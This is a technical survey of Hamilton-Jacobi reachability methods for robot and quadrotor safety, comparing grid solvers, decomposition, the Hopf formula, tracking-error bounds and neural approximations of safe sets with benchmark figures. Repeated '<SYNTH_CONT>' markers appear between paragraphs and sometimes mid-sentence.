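Engineers usually solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation numerically on a grid. A finer grid brings the result closer to the true safety value. For robots with up to four state variables, a computer can now solve the equation in a fraction of a second. But each further variable multiplies the work by at least the number of grid points along its axis, and a full quadrotor model has twelve variables. Several methods avoid the full grid, but they simplify the model, produce a smaller safe set, or label some unsafe states as safe.

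### How a grid solver works

The solver lays a regular grid over the state space, with N points along each of the d axes, and stores its current estimate of V at each point. It starts with the safety margin ℓ and works backwards in small time steps. In each step it estimates the gradient ∇V at every point from the differences between the values at neighbouring points. It then calculates the rate ∇V · f under the best control and the worst disturbance, multiplies it by the length of the step, and adds the result to V. It keeps the smaller of the old and new values, so a state that has entered the backward reachable tube stays in it.

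The time step depends on the size of the grid cells. In each step, the solver updates a grid point using only nearby points. If the state could cross several cells in that time, the update would leave out points that affect the result, and the errors would grow without limit. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) therefore lets the fastest motion cover at most three quarters of a cell per step. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) adds up how many cells per second the state can cross along each axis and uses the inverse of that sum as the time step.

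A grid for the braking vehicle that covers distances up to 10 m and speeds up to 6 m/s, with 101 points on each axis, has cells of 0.1 m by 0.06 m/s. At 6 m/s the state crosses 60 cells a second along the distance axis, and braking at 4 m/s² moves it across 67 cells a second along the speed axis. The rule of Bui and colleagues allows a time step of 1/127 of a second. A two-second horizon therefore takes 254 steps on 10,201 points, or 2.6 million updates. Halving the cell width in both directions gives four times as many points and twice as many steps, so the number of updates grows eightfold.

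A grid with N points along each of d axes has N^d points, and the number of steps grows in proportion to N, so the computing time grows roughly as N^(d+1). Doubling N multiplies that time by 32 with four variables and by 8,192 with twelve. The work per point also rises somewhat with d, because the gradient has one component for each axis.

### A grid for twelve variables

A grid with 31 points per axis is coarse, with points 33 cm apart over a range of 10 m and about 12 degrees apart over a full turn. Even so, a grid with twelve axes has about 8 × 10^17 points. At 4 bytes per point, a single copy of V takes about 3 exabytes, or about 160 million times the memory of the 20 GB graphics processor (GPU) that Weekly and Bayen used. The quaternion model has a thirteenth variable, which multiplies the memory required by 31.

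Ten points per axis would reduce the memory to 4 terabytes, which a large server can hold. But the points would be 1.1 m apart, so a 2 m braking distance would span fewer than two cells.

Computing time is an obstacle as well as memory. Weekly and Bayen use a GPU to solve a problem with four variables and 31 points per axis in 16 ms. At the same rate per point, a problem with twelve variables and 31 points per axis would take about 440 years, even if the GPU could store the grid.

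### Measured times

Kevin Weekly and Alexandre Bayen's solver handles two, three or four state variables. Much of its speed comes from doing each stage of the update in a single GPU program, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory. It also calculates the time step once in advance, because the top speeds in the test problems don't change during the solution. The test problems with three and four variables are pursuit games, in which one vehicle tries to catch another.

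| State variables | Points per axis | Time per solution | Solutions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 8.9 ms | 112 |
| 3 | 101 | 102 ms | 9.8 |
| 4 | 31 | 16.4 ms | 61 |
| 4 | 51 | 222 ms | 4.5 |

The formula predicts the growth in computing time fairly well but not precisely. With four variables, going from 31 to 51 points should multiply the time by (51/31)^5, or 12, but the measured factor is 13.5. A likely reason is that the solver needs several copies of the larger grid, which take 27 MB each and together probably exceed the GPU's 40 MB of fast cache memory. With three variables, going from 51 to 101 points should multiply the time by 15.4, but the measured factor is 11.4, probably because the smaller grid doesn't use the whole GPU.

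Weekly and Bayen's summary gives a speed of 112 solutions a second, which applies to the coarser of the two grids with three variables. On the NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to build into a robot, the problem with four variables and 31 points takes 54 ms. They write that the exponential growth with the number of variables is unchanged and that "we only move the constants". For more than four variables, they recommend splitting the system or learning the value function.

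Even a solver of this kind has a margin of error. With default settings, Weekly and Bayen's tube for the pursuit game with four variables was 7.1 to 7.5% smaller than the one from hj_reachability, an established program that uses the same general method. They traced the difference to how strongly the solver smooths the solution and how it extends the solution past the edge of the grid. After they aligned both settings, the two tubes agreed to within 0.6%. In a safety problem, a smaller tube means a larger safe set, so on a coarse grid these settings can affect whether several per cent of the tube counts as safe.

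Weekly and Bayen have not yet reported a test of their solver inside a safety filter. They ran a closed-loop simulation in which six quadcopters fought wildfires in changing wind, but the solver used only positions on a map to determine which drone could reach a fire first. To test their claim most directly, they propose comparing a robot whose safety filter recomputes the tube as the disturbance changes with the same robot using either a tube computed in advance or a neural approximation.

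A simple model of a drone moving in a vertical plane has four state variables, two positions and two velocities, and its commands are tilt and thrust. It assumes that the drone tilts instantly. In the earlier example, a real quadrotor took 0.2 seconds to tilt and needed another 0.8 m to stop. The disturbance bound has to cover that error, or the model has to include the tilt angle and its rate, which brings it to six variables.

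Six is also the highest number of dimensions that Bui and colleagues report for OptimizedDP, their software library for ordinary processors. OptimizedDP calculates the new value point by point, so it needs far less memory than older MATLAB tools, which stored every intermediate quantity in an array as large as the grid. Its largest example, an underwater vehicle modeled on a grid with 25 points per axis (244 million in total), took 24 hours on a 16-thread desktop processor. Bui and colleagues regard six dimensions as the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 GB of memory.

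Their other times can't be used to test the N^(d+1) formula. A problem with four variables and 13 million points took 19 seconds, while one with five variables and 102 million points took 7 seconds in one comparison and 0.72 seconds in another. The two problems probably differed in their dynamics or horizon, but that would not explain why what appears to be the same five-variable run has two different times.

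A calculation that takes a day is still useful if the robot can store the result and look it up in flight. When an obstacle appears or the wind changes, the stored result is out of date, but the solver can start from it instead of from ℓ. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) proves that the new result errs only on the conservative side, and that it is exact if the starting value is nowhere below the true one. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) applies the same idea to resolution, solving first on a coarse grid and then refining the solution on a fine one. With four variables, a grid with half as many points per axis takes only about 1/32 as much computation. Both methods save time steps but don't reduce the number of points on the final grid, so they don't raise the limit on dimension.

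### Splitting the robot into subsystems

Bansal and colleagues describe how to split some robots' dynamics into subsystems that a solver can treat separately, even if they share variables and controls. The way a subsystem's variables change must not depend on any variable outside it. The planar quadrotor, which has six variables, splits into two subsystems. One contains the horizontal position and velocity, the other contains the vertical position and velocity, and both contain the tilt angle and its rate. At 21 points per axis, two grids of 194,000 points each replace one of 86 million.

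Bansal and colleagues also report results for a ten-variable quadrotor model that is valid near hover. At small angles, motion in each horizontal direction depends on only one of the two tilt angles, so the model splits into subsystems of four, four and two variables. The full twelve-variable model doesn't split as well, because its horizontal acceleration depends on all three angles, which in turn depend on all three angular velocities. The smallest subsystem that contains a horizontal position therefore has eight variables and would take 3.4 terabytes to store on a grid with 31 points per axis.

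After solving the subsystems, the method combines their values. If the robot must avoid two walls, each involving one subsystem, the combined value is the smaller of the two subsystem values. This can be wrong, because the method solves each subsystem as if it had the whole control effort available.

Suppose a drone flies horizontally into the corner of a room, approaching each of the two walls at 4 m/s. It can accelerate at up to 4 m/s² in any direction. In each subsystem's analysis, the drone can stop within 2 m. But braking in both directions at once leaves only 2.83 m/s² for each, so the drone needs 2.83 m. At 2.4 m from both walls, the combined value is +0.4 m but the true value is −0.43 m, so the drone crashes even though both subsystems classify the state as safe.

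Such states are called leaking corners. In *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, He, Mariappan and colleagues find that they occur in safety problems when the failure set is a union of parts, such as several walls. The combined value at these states is never below the true value, so any error makes a state look safer than it is. This is a serious restriction because most rooms and streets contain several obstacles.

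The same mistake can also occur without decomposition. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) simulated a wheeled robot that had to keep moving forward at 0.1 m/s or more. The robot had a correct safety value for each of two obstacles and used the smaller one. This marked an area between the obstacles as safe, although the robot could not avoid both from there, and collisions followed.

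He and colleagues published a repair for leaking corners in 2025. Where one sub-value is clearly lower than the other, the controller can use its full effort against that danger. The conflict arises where the two are nearly equal. The method therefore uses the full equation on the full grid to recalculate all states whose sub-values differ by less than a threshold, then continues to their neighbours for as long as the values keep changing. In a test with two variables and ten time steps, the threshold identified 1,001 of the 1,344 wrong points, and recalculating neighbours corrected the rest.

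On the planar quadrotor with six variables, 3.9 million of the 86 million points were wrong after a single step of 0.02 seconds, by at most 0.04. After the repair, all points matched a direct calculation, but He and colleagues made this comparison for one step only. A horizon of 0.1 seconds took 263 seconds to compute. The repair took 251 of those seconds, using a Python program that didn't run in parallel. At that rate, a horizon of one second, the time the braking vehicle needs to stop from 4 m/s, would take about 44 minutes. A faster program could cut this considerably, but the repair works on the full grid, and for the hover model with ten variables that grid would take up 67 terabytes even at 21 points per axis.

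Another way of splitting the system avoids unsafe errors by treating a variable that links two subsystems as a disturbance. For example, the solver for horizontal motion might assume that the vertical speed always takes the worst value within its limits. According to Bansal and colleagues, such methods err on the conservative side, and one of them lets the designer trade conservatism for computing time. The resulting safe set is smaller, as with any generous disturbance bound.

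### The Hopf formula and linear envelopes

The Hopf formula gives the value at one chosen state without calculating it anywhere else. In its simplest form, the robot's rate of change f depends on the control and the disturbance but not on the state, and the margin ℓ is a convex function, as it is for the distance to a single round pillar. Let h(p) be the maximum over u and minimum over d of p · f(u, d), which is the expression from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation with an unknown vector p in place of the gradient. The value for a horizon of T seconds is then

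V(x, T) = max over p of { p · x − ℓ*(p) + T h(p) }

where ℓ*(p) is the largest value that p · y − ℓ(y) takes over all states y.

Suppose a drone can fly along a line at up to 2 m/s in either direction and must stay more than 1 m from a pole at x = 0. The margin is |x| − 1, so ℓ*(p) equals 1 for p between −1 and 1 and is infinite otherwise, while h(p) is 2|p|. For x = 3 m and T = 1 s, the maximum is at p = 1 and equals 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 m. This is correct because the drone can reach 5 m, where its margin is 4 m. The search was over a single number, p, and needed no grid. With twelve state variables, the search would be over twelve numbers, instead of a grid of 8 × 10^17 points.

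A change of variables brings linear systems into a similar form, with an integral over time in place of T h(p). Bansal and colleagues mention a search that varies one component of p at a time and starts from several points. If the search stops before it finds the maximum in the formula above, the computed value is too low, which is a conservative error. A filter has to repeat the search for every state it checks, whereas a grid needs only a lookup. The formula above gives the margin only at the end of the horizon. It therefore describes the backward reachable set, not the tube, and would miss the drone that passes through a thin pole halfway.

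The main restriction is that the dynamics must be linear. A quadrotor is almost linear near hover, so the ten-variable model can be solved there. Far from hover, the linear model predicts the wrong motion, and this error can make unsafe states look safe. Having several obstacles is a further difficulty because the margin is then no longer convex. Solving for each obstacle separately and taking the smallest value brings back the leaking corners, which are states marked safe because the robot can avoid each obstacle alone, even though it can't avoid all of them.

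Sharpless, Chow and Herbert extend the approach to nonlinear robots using conservative linear envelopes. According to Weekly and Bayen's summary of this line of work, the method bounds the difference between the robot and a linear model and treats that difference as an adversary. The result is conservative if the bound is correct. The method remains usable at high dimension, so in principle it can handle the full quadrotor.

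The safe set becomes more conservative as the robot departs further from the linear model. At constant height, a quadrotor tilted by an angle φ accelerates sideways at g tan φ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The linear model for hover predicts gφ, with the angle in radians. The two differ by 0.2 m/s² at 22 degrees, the tilt needed to brake at 4 m/s², and by 2.1 m/s² at 45 degrees. In the earlier table, a disturbance bound of 2 m/s² doubled the stopping distance of a vehicle braking at 4 m/s². The envelope would hardly affect a drone that flies gently, but one built for aerobatics might lose much of its safe set. Fitting the linear model to the whole range of angles instead of to hover alone would reduce the loss.

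### Planning with a tracking-error bound

FaSTrack (Fast and Safe Tracking) does the heavy computation before the flight and plans with a simple model during it. Bansal and colleagues describe a planner that moves an imaginary point through the surroundings while the real robot follows it. Before the flight, a solver computes a game in which the robot acts to stay close to the point, while the point's motion and the wind act to separate them. The solution gives a guaranteed limit on the distance between the two and a controller that keeps the robot within that limit. In flight, the planner enlarges every obstacle by this limit and can ignore the robot's dynamics.

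In a simple case with no wind, the point moves along a line at up to 1 m/s and can reverse instantly, and the drone can accelerate at up to 4 m/s². The limit is then 0.25 m, and the drone does best to trail the point by that distance. If the point reverses, the two pass each other at a relative speed that starts at 2 m/s and falls to zero over the 0.5 seconds the drone needs to match the new velocity. Their relative position changes by 0.5 m in that time, so the drone ends up trailing by 0.25 m on the other side. In general, the limit is w²/a for a top planning speed w and a maximum acceleration a.

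At 2 m/s the limit is therefore 1 m, four times as large. A 1.5 m gap between two obstacles is passable at the lower planning speed, where the enlarged obstacles leave 1 m free, but closed at 2 m/s. The real drone might well fit through at 2 m/s, because a sensible planner doesn't reverse at full speed mid-gap. FaSTrack errs on the side of caution because it assumes the worst planner behaviour everywhere. The guarantee also requires that the robot starts within the limit and that the disturbance stays within its bound.

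Bansal and colleagues report that a ten-variable quadrotor model tracked a three-dimensional path. FaSTrack works with relative positions, so the solution doesn't depend on where the obstacles are, and a drone can use the same limit in any building. But the game still has to be solved, and for a robot that doesn't split into small subsystems, this is as hard as computing a safe set. The underwater vehicle problem, which took OptimizedDP 24 hours, was of this kind.

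### Repairing an approximate value on a grid

Neural networks can approximate V for many more variables than a grid can hold, but with errors in unknown places. Tonkens and colleagues start a grid solver from such an approximation, or from any other rough safety value. If most of the value is correct, the solver only has to correct the rest.

HJ-Patch, the faster algorithm from Tonkens and colleagues, copies the approximate value function onto a grid and marks the points near the border of the safe set. At each marked point, it checks whether the best control can keep the value from falling, even under the worst disturbance. If not, it lowers the value and marks the neighbouring points. It unmarks points whose value does not change and stops when no marked points remain. They prove that, up to the accuracy of the grid, the remaining set is the largest part of the original safe set in which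 the robot can stay indefinitely.

HJ-Patch can therefore remove regions that the network wrongly labeled safe, but it cannot restore regions that the network wrongly excluded. A second algorithm, RefineCBF, updates every point and can also enlarge the safe set. An earlier paper, *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022), shows that RefineCBF's refined set always lies inside the one that standard reachability would give, so its remaining error is also conservative.

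Both guarantees hold once the algorithm has converged. Before that, the set may still contain states from which the robot will crash. HJ-Patch never adds such states while the surroundings stay the same, so stopping it early leaves a set no worse than the original. However, a new obstacle can make the robot's current state unsafe, and repairing the value function cannot make that state safe again.

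In one simulation, a wheeled robot with four state variables discovered obstacles as it drove. The filter ran 50 times a second, but the value function updated only one to three times a second, so at 1 m/s the robot travelled 0.3 to 1 m between updates. Recomputing the value function from scratch for each new obstacle was too slow and led to collisions. HJ-Patch, running on a CPU, kept the robot safe in nine of ten runs. Judging by the logs, a communication delay probably caused the other failure. RefineCBF was too slow on the same CPU and needed a GPU.

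Such repairs may be less necessary at low dimension. Weekly and Bayen's solver takes 16 ms to solve a four-variable problem from scratch on a coarse grid, while updates in this simulation are at least a third of a second apart. The problems differ, so it is unclear whether a fresh solution would have arrived in time to prevent the collisions.

Tonkens and colleagues also simulated the planar drone model with two positions and two velocities. The goal lay behind an obstacle, and the drone could treat space as free only if its camera had seen it. A filter whose only backup manoeuvre was to stop and hover kept the drone safe but left it stuck in front of the obstacle. RefineCBF steered the drone over the obstacle and enlarged the safe set as new space came into view. Because its value function included velocity, RefineCBF pushed the drone upwards earlier at higher speeds. HJ-Patch could not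 be included in this comparison because it cannot enlarge the safe set.

Tonkens and colleagues have handled at most four variables during operation. HJ-Patch has the solver update fewer grid points, but it still stores a value for every point. Used in this form on a network trained for the full quadrotor, it would need the same 3 exabytes as a solver that starts from scratch.

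## Simulation benchmarks: how accurate learned safe sets are

Storing a full quadrotor's safety value on a grid would take exabytes, whereas a neural network that approximates it can fit into a few megabytes. But nobody knows how large the network's errors are or where they occur. With twelve or thirteen state variables, there is no exact value to compare against, so researchers simulate flights from many random states and count how often the network misclassifies the outcome. In such tests, the best methods of 2026 seldom label a state safe if their own controller fails from it. They still reject many safe states in tight or crowded spaces, and the quadrotor accuracy tests include no wind or other disturbance.

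### DeepReach: training on the error of the equation

Bansal and Tomlin's *DeepReach* (2020) trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation directly, without any examples of correct values. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, describe a version in which the network's output O enters the formula

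V(x, t) = ℓ(x) + (T − t) · O(x, t)

Time t runs from 0 to T, the end of the horizon. At t = T, V equals the margin whatever the network outputs.

The training program picks random states and times, calculates how V changes with time and with each state variable, and puts these rates into the equation. The residual is the amount by which the result differs from zero, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the average residual. It starts with times just before T and works backwards. The network is built from sine functions, whose derivatives are smooth and accurate.

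A small average residual does not guarantee a correct value. If the network sets V equal to the margin at all times, the residual is zero in every state where the robot can keep its margin from falling. For the braking vehicle, this includes every state where it moves away from the wall. On a simulated race car with seven state variables, DeepReach's training settled on this function, which ignores momentum. DeepReach failed even on a drone that only moves up and down between a floor and a ceiling 3 m apart. The root-mean-square error was about 2.8, and the safe set was far too large.

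Jang and Xiao (2026) give a reason for errors in this direction. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, they prove that, without disturbances, a function that satisfies the equation everywhere except on a set of zero volume can overestimate the true safety value but not underestimate it.

For example, suppose a crash is unavoidable throughout some region, so the true value V is −1 there, and the drone can fly sideways at up to 1 m/s. A network could add a tent-shaped error to V. The sides of the tent slope at 1 per metre, and the crease at the top rises by 1 for every extra second of horizon. On the sides, flying towards the crease raises V by 1 per second and the passing of time lowers it by the same amount, so the equation holds. It fails only at the crease, which random samples almost never hit. Once V at the crease rises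 above zero, the states around it look safe. A pit of the same shape would violate the equation on its sides too, so training would tend to remove it.

The theorem concerns functions that fit the equation almost perfectly. In Jang and Xiao's experiments, partly trained DeepReach networks erred in both directions.

### DeepReachMPC: adding simulated manoeuvres

Feng, Qiu and Bansal's own method, DeepReachMPC, gives the network training examples generated with model predictive control (MPC), which chooses a robot's actions by simulating candidate manoeuvres and keeping the best. To label a state, the method simulates 100 random variations of a control sequence, keeps the one with the highest minimum margin, and varies that one again, for ten rounds in all. The label is the lowest margin on the best trajectory. Because no simulated manoeuvre can be better than the best possible one, the labels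 do not exceed the true value, apart from errors caused by the simulator's time steps.

The network first learns from the labels alone, then from the labels and the residual together while the horizon grows backwards. Random search rarely finds good long manoeuvres, so the method uses short ones. After every 0.2 seconds of added horizon, it computes new labels, using the value learned so far to score the state where each short manoeuvre ends. A final stage adds a penalty factor of 100 for states that the network labels safe although the simulated manoeuvre failed.

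For a quadrotor with 13 state variables that had to avoid a cylinder, the part of the learned safe set that passed a statistical test covered 93.69% of the state space, compared with 71.26% for DeepReach alone. A network trained only on labels reached 42.99%, even with 15 million of them. Without the gradual extension of the horizon, no part of the set passed. The environment was fairly open, however, since states in collision with the cylinder filled only 3.09% of the tested volume.

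DeepReachMPC's typical failure occurs where the safety value has sharp edges. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, September 2026) shows DeepReachMPC's value function for a quadrotor near a gate. The sine functions produce ripples there that hide the border of the safe set.

### ISAACS: learning against an adversary

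ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac presented in 2023, uses reinforcement learning and needs no derivatives of the value. It trains a critic that estimates the safety value, a control policy for the robot, and a disturbance policy. The simulator runs episodes with both policies. At each visited state, training moves the critic's estimate towards the right side of a discounted safety Bellman equation. It then shifts the control policy towards actions with higher estimated values and the disturbance policy towards actions with lower ones.

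The networks are hard to train because each one's training target depends on the others, and all of them keep changing. Suppose the disturbance policy has learned to push a drone to the left in a narrow corridor. The control policy learns to lean right, the disturbance policy switches to pushing right, and the control policy has to adapt again. Meanwhile, the critic has learned partly from episodes against opponents that have since changed. Feng, Sahin and colleagues add that no fixed boundary value anchors the estimate, so errors can accumulate over a long horizon. Discounting adds further error because it makes distant failures look safe.

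*MAGICS* (2024) presents a variant that accounts for the dependence between the networks during training, and proves that they converge to an equilibrium of the game if they start close enough to it. That equilibrium is not necessarily the true safety value.

### Training backwards in windows

Feng, Sahin and colleagues' method also works backwards from the end of the horizon. It divides the horizon into windows, each with its own value network and policy network, and trains the last window first. It uses eight windows for a quadrotor with a one-second horizon.

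Within a window, the method works backwards through the time steps. To find a good action in a given state, it simulates one step with a control input at its highest setting and one with it at its lowest, then keeps the setting that leads to the state with the better value. It does the same for each of the other inputs. For a disturbance, it keeps the worse setting. A quadrotor has four inputs, so each state takes eight evaluations of the value network and no derivatives. Testing only the extremes works for short time steps because each input affects the motion in proportion to its size, so if a little more thrust raises the value, full thrust raises it most.

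The policy network learns to copy these actions. Half of the value network's training targets use the value one step ahead under the extreme actions, and the other half use a simulated flight of up to five steps under the learned policy. Once a window is complete, the method simulates flights to the window's end, corrects the value network against the results, and freezes both networks. The frozen value then serves as the known end point for the window before it.

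The method tends to be conservative because it considers only extreme actions. On a narrow mountain ridge, for example, it would label a state unsafe if full steering in either direction would send the vehicle over the edge, even if a slight turn would keep it on the path. Feng, Sahin and colleagues prove that, without disturbances, this restriction can only make the safe set smaller, and that the loss disappears as the time step shrinks to zero. The proof does not cover the networks' learning errors, which carry over to the preceding window if the correction misses them.

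With shorter time steps, such errors can also accumulate over more steps. In a test with two vehicles, the success rate was 82% with steps of 0.025 seconds, 99.7% with 0.05, 93.5% with 0.075 and 79% with 0.3. The drop from 99.7% to 82% is large for a safety controller, although Feng, Sahin and colleagues consider the method relatively insensitive to the step length.

### A quadrotor and a gate

Feng, Sahin and colleagues compared three of these methods on a quadrotor that flies through a 1 m wide square opening in an infinite wall. The drone must keep moving forward at 0.5 to 4.5 m/s, so it can't stop in front of the wall. Its sideways and vertical speeds must stay below 2 m/s and its rotation about each axis below 4.5 radians per second. The model has 13 state variables, the horizon is one second, and there is no disturbance. They evaluated 100,000 random starting states and repeated the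 training with five seeds.

| Method | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Flights without failure | States labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReachMPC | 1.95% | 78.40% | 0.63% | 2.06% |
| ISAACS | 67.67% | undefined | 0% | 67.67% |
| Backward windows | 0.14% | 20.44% | 4.82% | 3.73% |

ISAACS has no false-unsafe rate because none of its flights succeeded.

About 94% of the states that DeepReachMPC labels safe end in failure, compared with 3 to 4% for the backward-window method. DeepReachMPC labels only 2.06% of all states safe, and the failing states that it labels safe make up about 1.9% of all states. Its false-safe rate is still only 1.95% because almost every starting state leads to failure.

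These rates do not show whether the safety value or the controller is at fault, because each method's own controller determines which states count as failures. The backward-window controller survives from 4.82% of the states, so at least that many are safe. DeepReachMPC may correctly label some of them safe even though its own controller fails there. The false-unsafe rate of 20.44% also depends on a controller, because it counts only safe states from which the backward-window controller survives. If a better controller could survive from more states, the true rate would probably be higher.

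The success rate of 4.82% may be due to the random starting states rather than a poor controller. Feng, Sahin and colleagues attribute most of the failures to gravity, which pulls the drone past its vertical speed limit whatever the controller does. Full thrust is twice what the drone needs to hover, so it can't hold its height when tilted by more than 60 degrees, as it is in three quarters of starts if the orientations are spread evenly. A drone that starts upside down with no vertical speed falls faster than 2 m/s after 0.2 seconds, even with its rotors off. In that time, the rotation limit lets it turn only about 53 degrees, too little to point its thrust upwards.

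It is more useful to compare it with other controllers. DeepReachMPC's MPC search survived from 0.3% of the states, and a carefully tuned controller of a similar kind survived from 2.1%. The backward-window controller is clearly better than both, but how close it comes to the best possible controller is unknown.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves with the official code, and say they tuned them carefully. Two of them, Feng and Bansal, also helped develop DeepReachMPC, so they were well placed to tune it. The result for ISAACS, which had no successful flights, is harder to interpret. This benchmark has no disturbance, so competition between the control and disturbance policies can't explain the failure. The researchers attribute it to a weak training signal, but unsuitable settings could also be the cause. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for the backward-window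 method than against ISAACS in general.

### How a false-safe rate can mislead

Feng, Sahin and colleagues also tested two cars that approach each other on a road partly blocked by a stranded vehicle. Both must reach the far side within eight seconds, so one has to give way early. The cars start at opposite ends, facing their goals and moving slowly, and all these starting states are safe by construction.

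The backward-window controller failed in 286 of 100,000 runs. Its safety value labelled every starting state safe, including the 286 that led to failure, so its false-safe rate is 286/286, or 100%. DeepReachMPC had a false-safe rate of 0% because it labelled every state unsafe, although its controller succeeded in 2.5% of the runs.

Making the backward-window method worse also improved its false-safe rate. With a time step of 0.3 seconds, the value labelled every state unsafe, so the false-safe rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the success rate fell to 79%. The share of failures among the states labelled safe, which was 0.29% in the main test, is more informative here.

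But none of these starting states is truly unsafe, so they can't be used to test whether the value function classifies unsafe states correctly. When Feng, Sahin and colleagues sampled the whole state space instead, the method labelled 4.99% of states safe, and its controller succeeded from 5.32%. In many of the other states, cars were facing the wrong way or heading for an obstacle at high speed.

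The test does provide good evidence for training in windows. The success rate fell from 99.71% to 9.32% with a single network for the whole horizon, and to 65.57% without the correction at the end of each window.

### Tests with 40 and 80 variables

The largest systems that Feng, Sahin and colleagues tested have 40 and 80 state variables. In each system, one variable, the publisher, influences all the others, the subscribers, which influence neither the publisher nor one another. The task is to reach a goal. The method wrongly predicted success for 2.3% of the failing states in the 40-variable system and 2.1% in the 80-variable system.

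The exact answer can be computed because the system splits into pairs, each containing the publisher and one subscriber. A 40-variable system becomes 39 two-variable problems, which a grid solver can handle easily. The pairs also follow the same equations, so a network can reuse what it learns about one pair for the others. A full quadrotor model doesn't split into such small parts.

DeepReachMPC did almost as well on the large systems, with rates of 2.6% and 2.1%, although it failed on the gate problem, which has only 13 variables. The test therefore shows that these networks can handle many inputs, but gives little evidence of how well they handle coupled motion.

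Feng, Qiu and Bansal used a similar system with 40 variables in 2025. DeepReachMPC took about three hours to train on it, the same as on the quadrotor, and they concluded that the computation depends mainly on the complexity of the problem, not the number of variables. The 40-variable system is weak support for this claim because it splits into pairs. Their race car is better evidence, because it has only seven variables but took five hours to train on.

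### Approaching the safe set from the inside

The methods above learn the safe set for one arrangement of obstacles. Jang and Xiao train a single network that takes the positions and sizes of nearby obstacles as input, so it doesn't need retraining for a new room. The network will make some errors because it has to cover a huge range of arrangements, so they designed the training to make those errors conservative.

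If the network's estimate W never exceeds the margin, and some control keeps W from falling wherever W ≥ 0, then every state with W ≥ 0 is safe. Applying that control from such a state keeps W at or above zero, so the margin stays at or above zero too. On the safe set, the true safety value is the upper limit of all functions that meet these conditions.

The network meets the first condition almost exactly because it subtracts a positive amount from a slightly smoothed margin. To meet the second, training raises the average of W but penalises states in which W would fall under every control, so the learned set grows from the inside until the penalty stops it. Jang and Xiao train with the DeepReach objective for the first half, to bring W close to the true value, and then switch to their own objective.

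The braking vehicle, which can brake at 4 m/s², shows how the two objectives differ. An estimate based on braking at 3 m/s² is too low, and it rises at a rate of v/3 under full braking. An estimate based on 5 m/s² is too high, and it falls at a rate of v/5 even under full braking. DeepReach's training penalises both errors. Jang and Xiao's penalty applies only to the overestimate, which is the dangerous error, while the term that raises the average of W corrects the underestimate.

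Jang and Xiao do not claim a guarantee, because training can leave some violations of the second condition. They first tested the method on a car with three state variables, for which a grid solver could compute the true safe set. In nine types of scene, the network found 96.7 to 99.9% of the safe set and labelled no unsafe state safe, within the accuracy of the grid. In a separate comparison, a network trained with the DeepReach objective throughout missed slightly less of the safe set (0.69% instead of 0.89%), but it labelled some unsafe states safe, and 0.14% of the runs ended in a collision.

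### A quadrotor among obstacles

Jang and Xiao then applied the method to a quadrotor model with ten state variables and no disturbance. The drone flies for one second among spherical obstacles, between a floor and a ceiling. It flies gently, because commanded tilt is limited to 10 degrees, which limits steady sideways acceleration to about 1.7 m/s². The dynamics split into smaller parts, but combining their separate solutions could produce leaking corners around the spheres.

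Instead of the exact safe set, Jang and Xiao used a reference set of states from which at least one of 1,027 control sequences avoids every obstacle for one second. They generated 1,024 of these sequences at random and added three simple manoeuvres. Every state in the reference set is safe, but the set omits safe states from which none of these sequences avoids every obstacle.

The table shows each method's recovered share, which is the fraction of the reference set it labels safe, and the collision rate of flights that start from states it labels safe. PCR+ExactBC is another network that takes the obstacles as input. DeepReach was trained separately for each scene.

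| Method | Sparse: recovered / collisions | Dense: recovered / collisions | Large room: recovered / collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR+ExactBC | 0.998 / 0.05% | 0.990 / 0.60% | 0.978 / 0.18% |
| DeepReach | 1.000 / 0.10% | 0.997 / 0.29% | 0.998 / 13.2% |
| Jang and Xiao | 0.995 / 0.004% | 0.793 / 0.16% | 0.964 / 0.025% |

Jang and Xiao's method had the fewest collisions in all three settings, but its safe set was much smaller among dense obstacles, where the recovered share fell from 0.995 to 0.79. The network accepts at most six nearby obstacles, so when there are more, the method replaces pairs of spheres with larger spheres that enclose both. This also treats the free space between them as occupied. In 59% of the dense cases, the merged spheres were larger than any in the training data. The 0.79 figure comes from only four scenes, chosen because DeepReach had also been trained on them.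 On all 16 dense scenes, the recovered share was 0.858.

These shares may overstate how much of the true safe set the method finds. The states missing from the reference set are probably those that need a precise manoeuvre, which random sequences rarely contain, and a cautious network is likely to reject these states too. The reference set also can't give a false-safe rate, because a state outside it may be safe.

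The collision rates reflect errors in both the safe set and the controller. For example, in the large room, all but 0.7% of the states DeepReach labelled safe belonged to the reference set, so a safe manoeuvre existed for nearly all of them, but its controller still collided in 13.2% of the flights. Jang and Xiao had given DeepReach the same training budget as in the small rooms, although the area was almost nine times larger.

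An average over all states labelled safe includes many easy starts far from any obstacle. Jang and Xiao's method collided in 0.3 to 0.5% of flights that started within 0.5 m of a sphere, which is far above its 0.004% average but still below the 1.1 to 2.0% for PCR+ExactBC.

The method's low collision rate also depended on a setting chosen for this robot. Jang and Xiao allowed violations of the second condition in 0.1% of cases for the car but only 0.01% for the quadrotor. With the car's setting, the quadrotor collided 2.5 to 15 times as often. When they tightened each method's threshold to the same level of statistical safety, their method kept the largest set only in the large room. PCR+ExactBC kept a slightly larger set in the sparse environment, and in the dense one it kept 61% of the tested states, compared with 50% for their method.

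### Tests with disturbances

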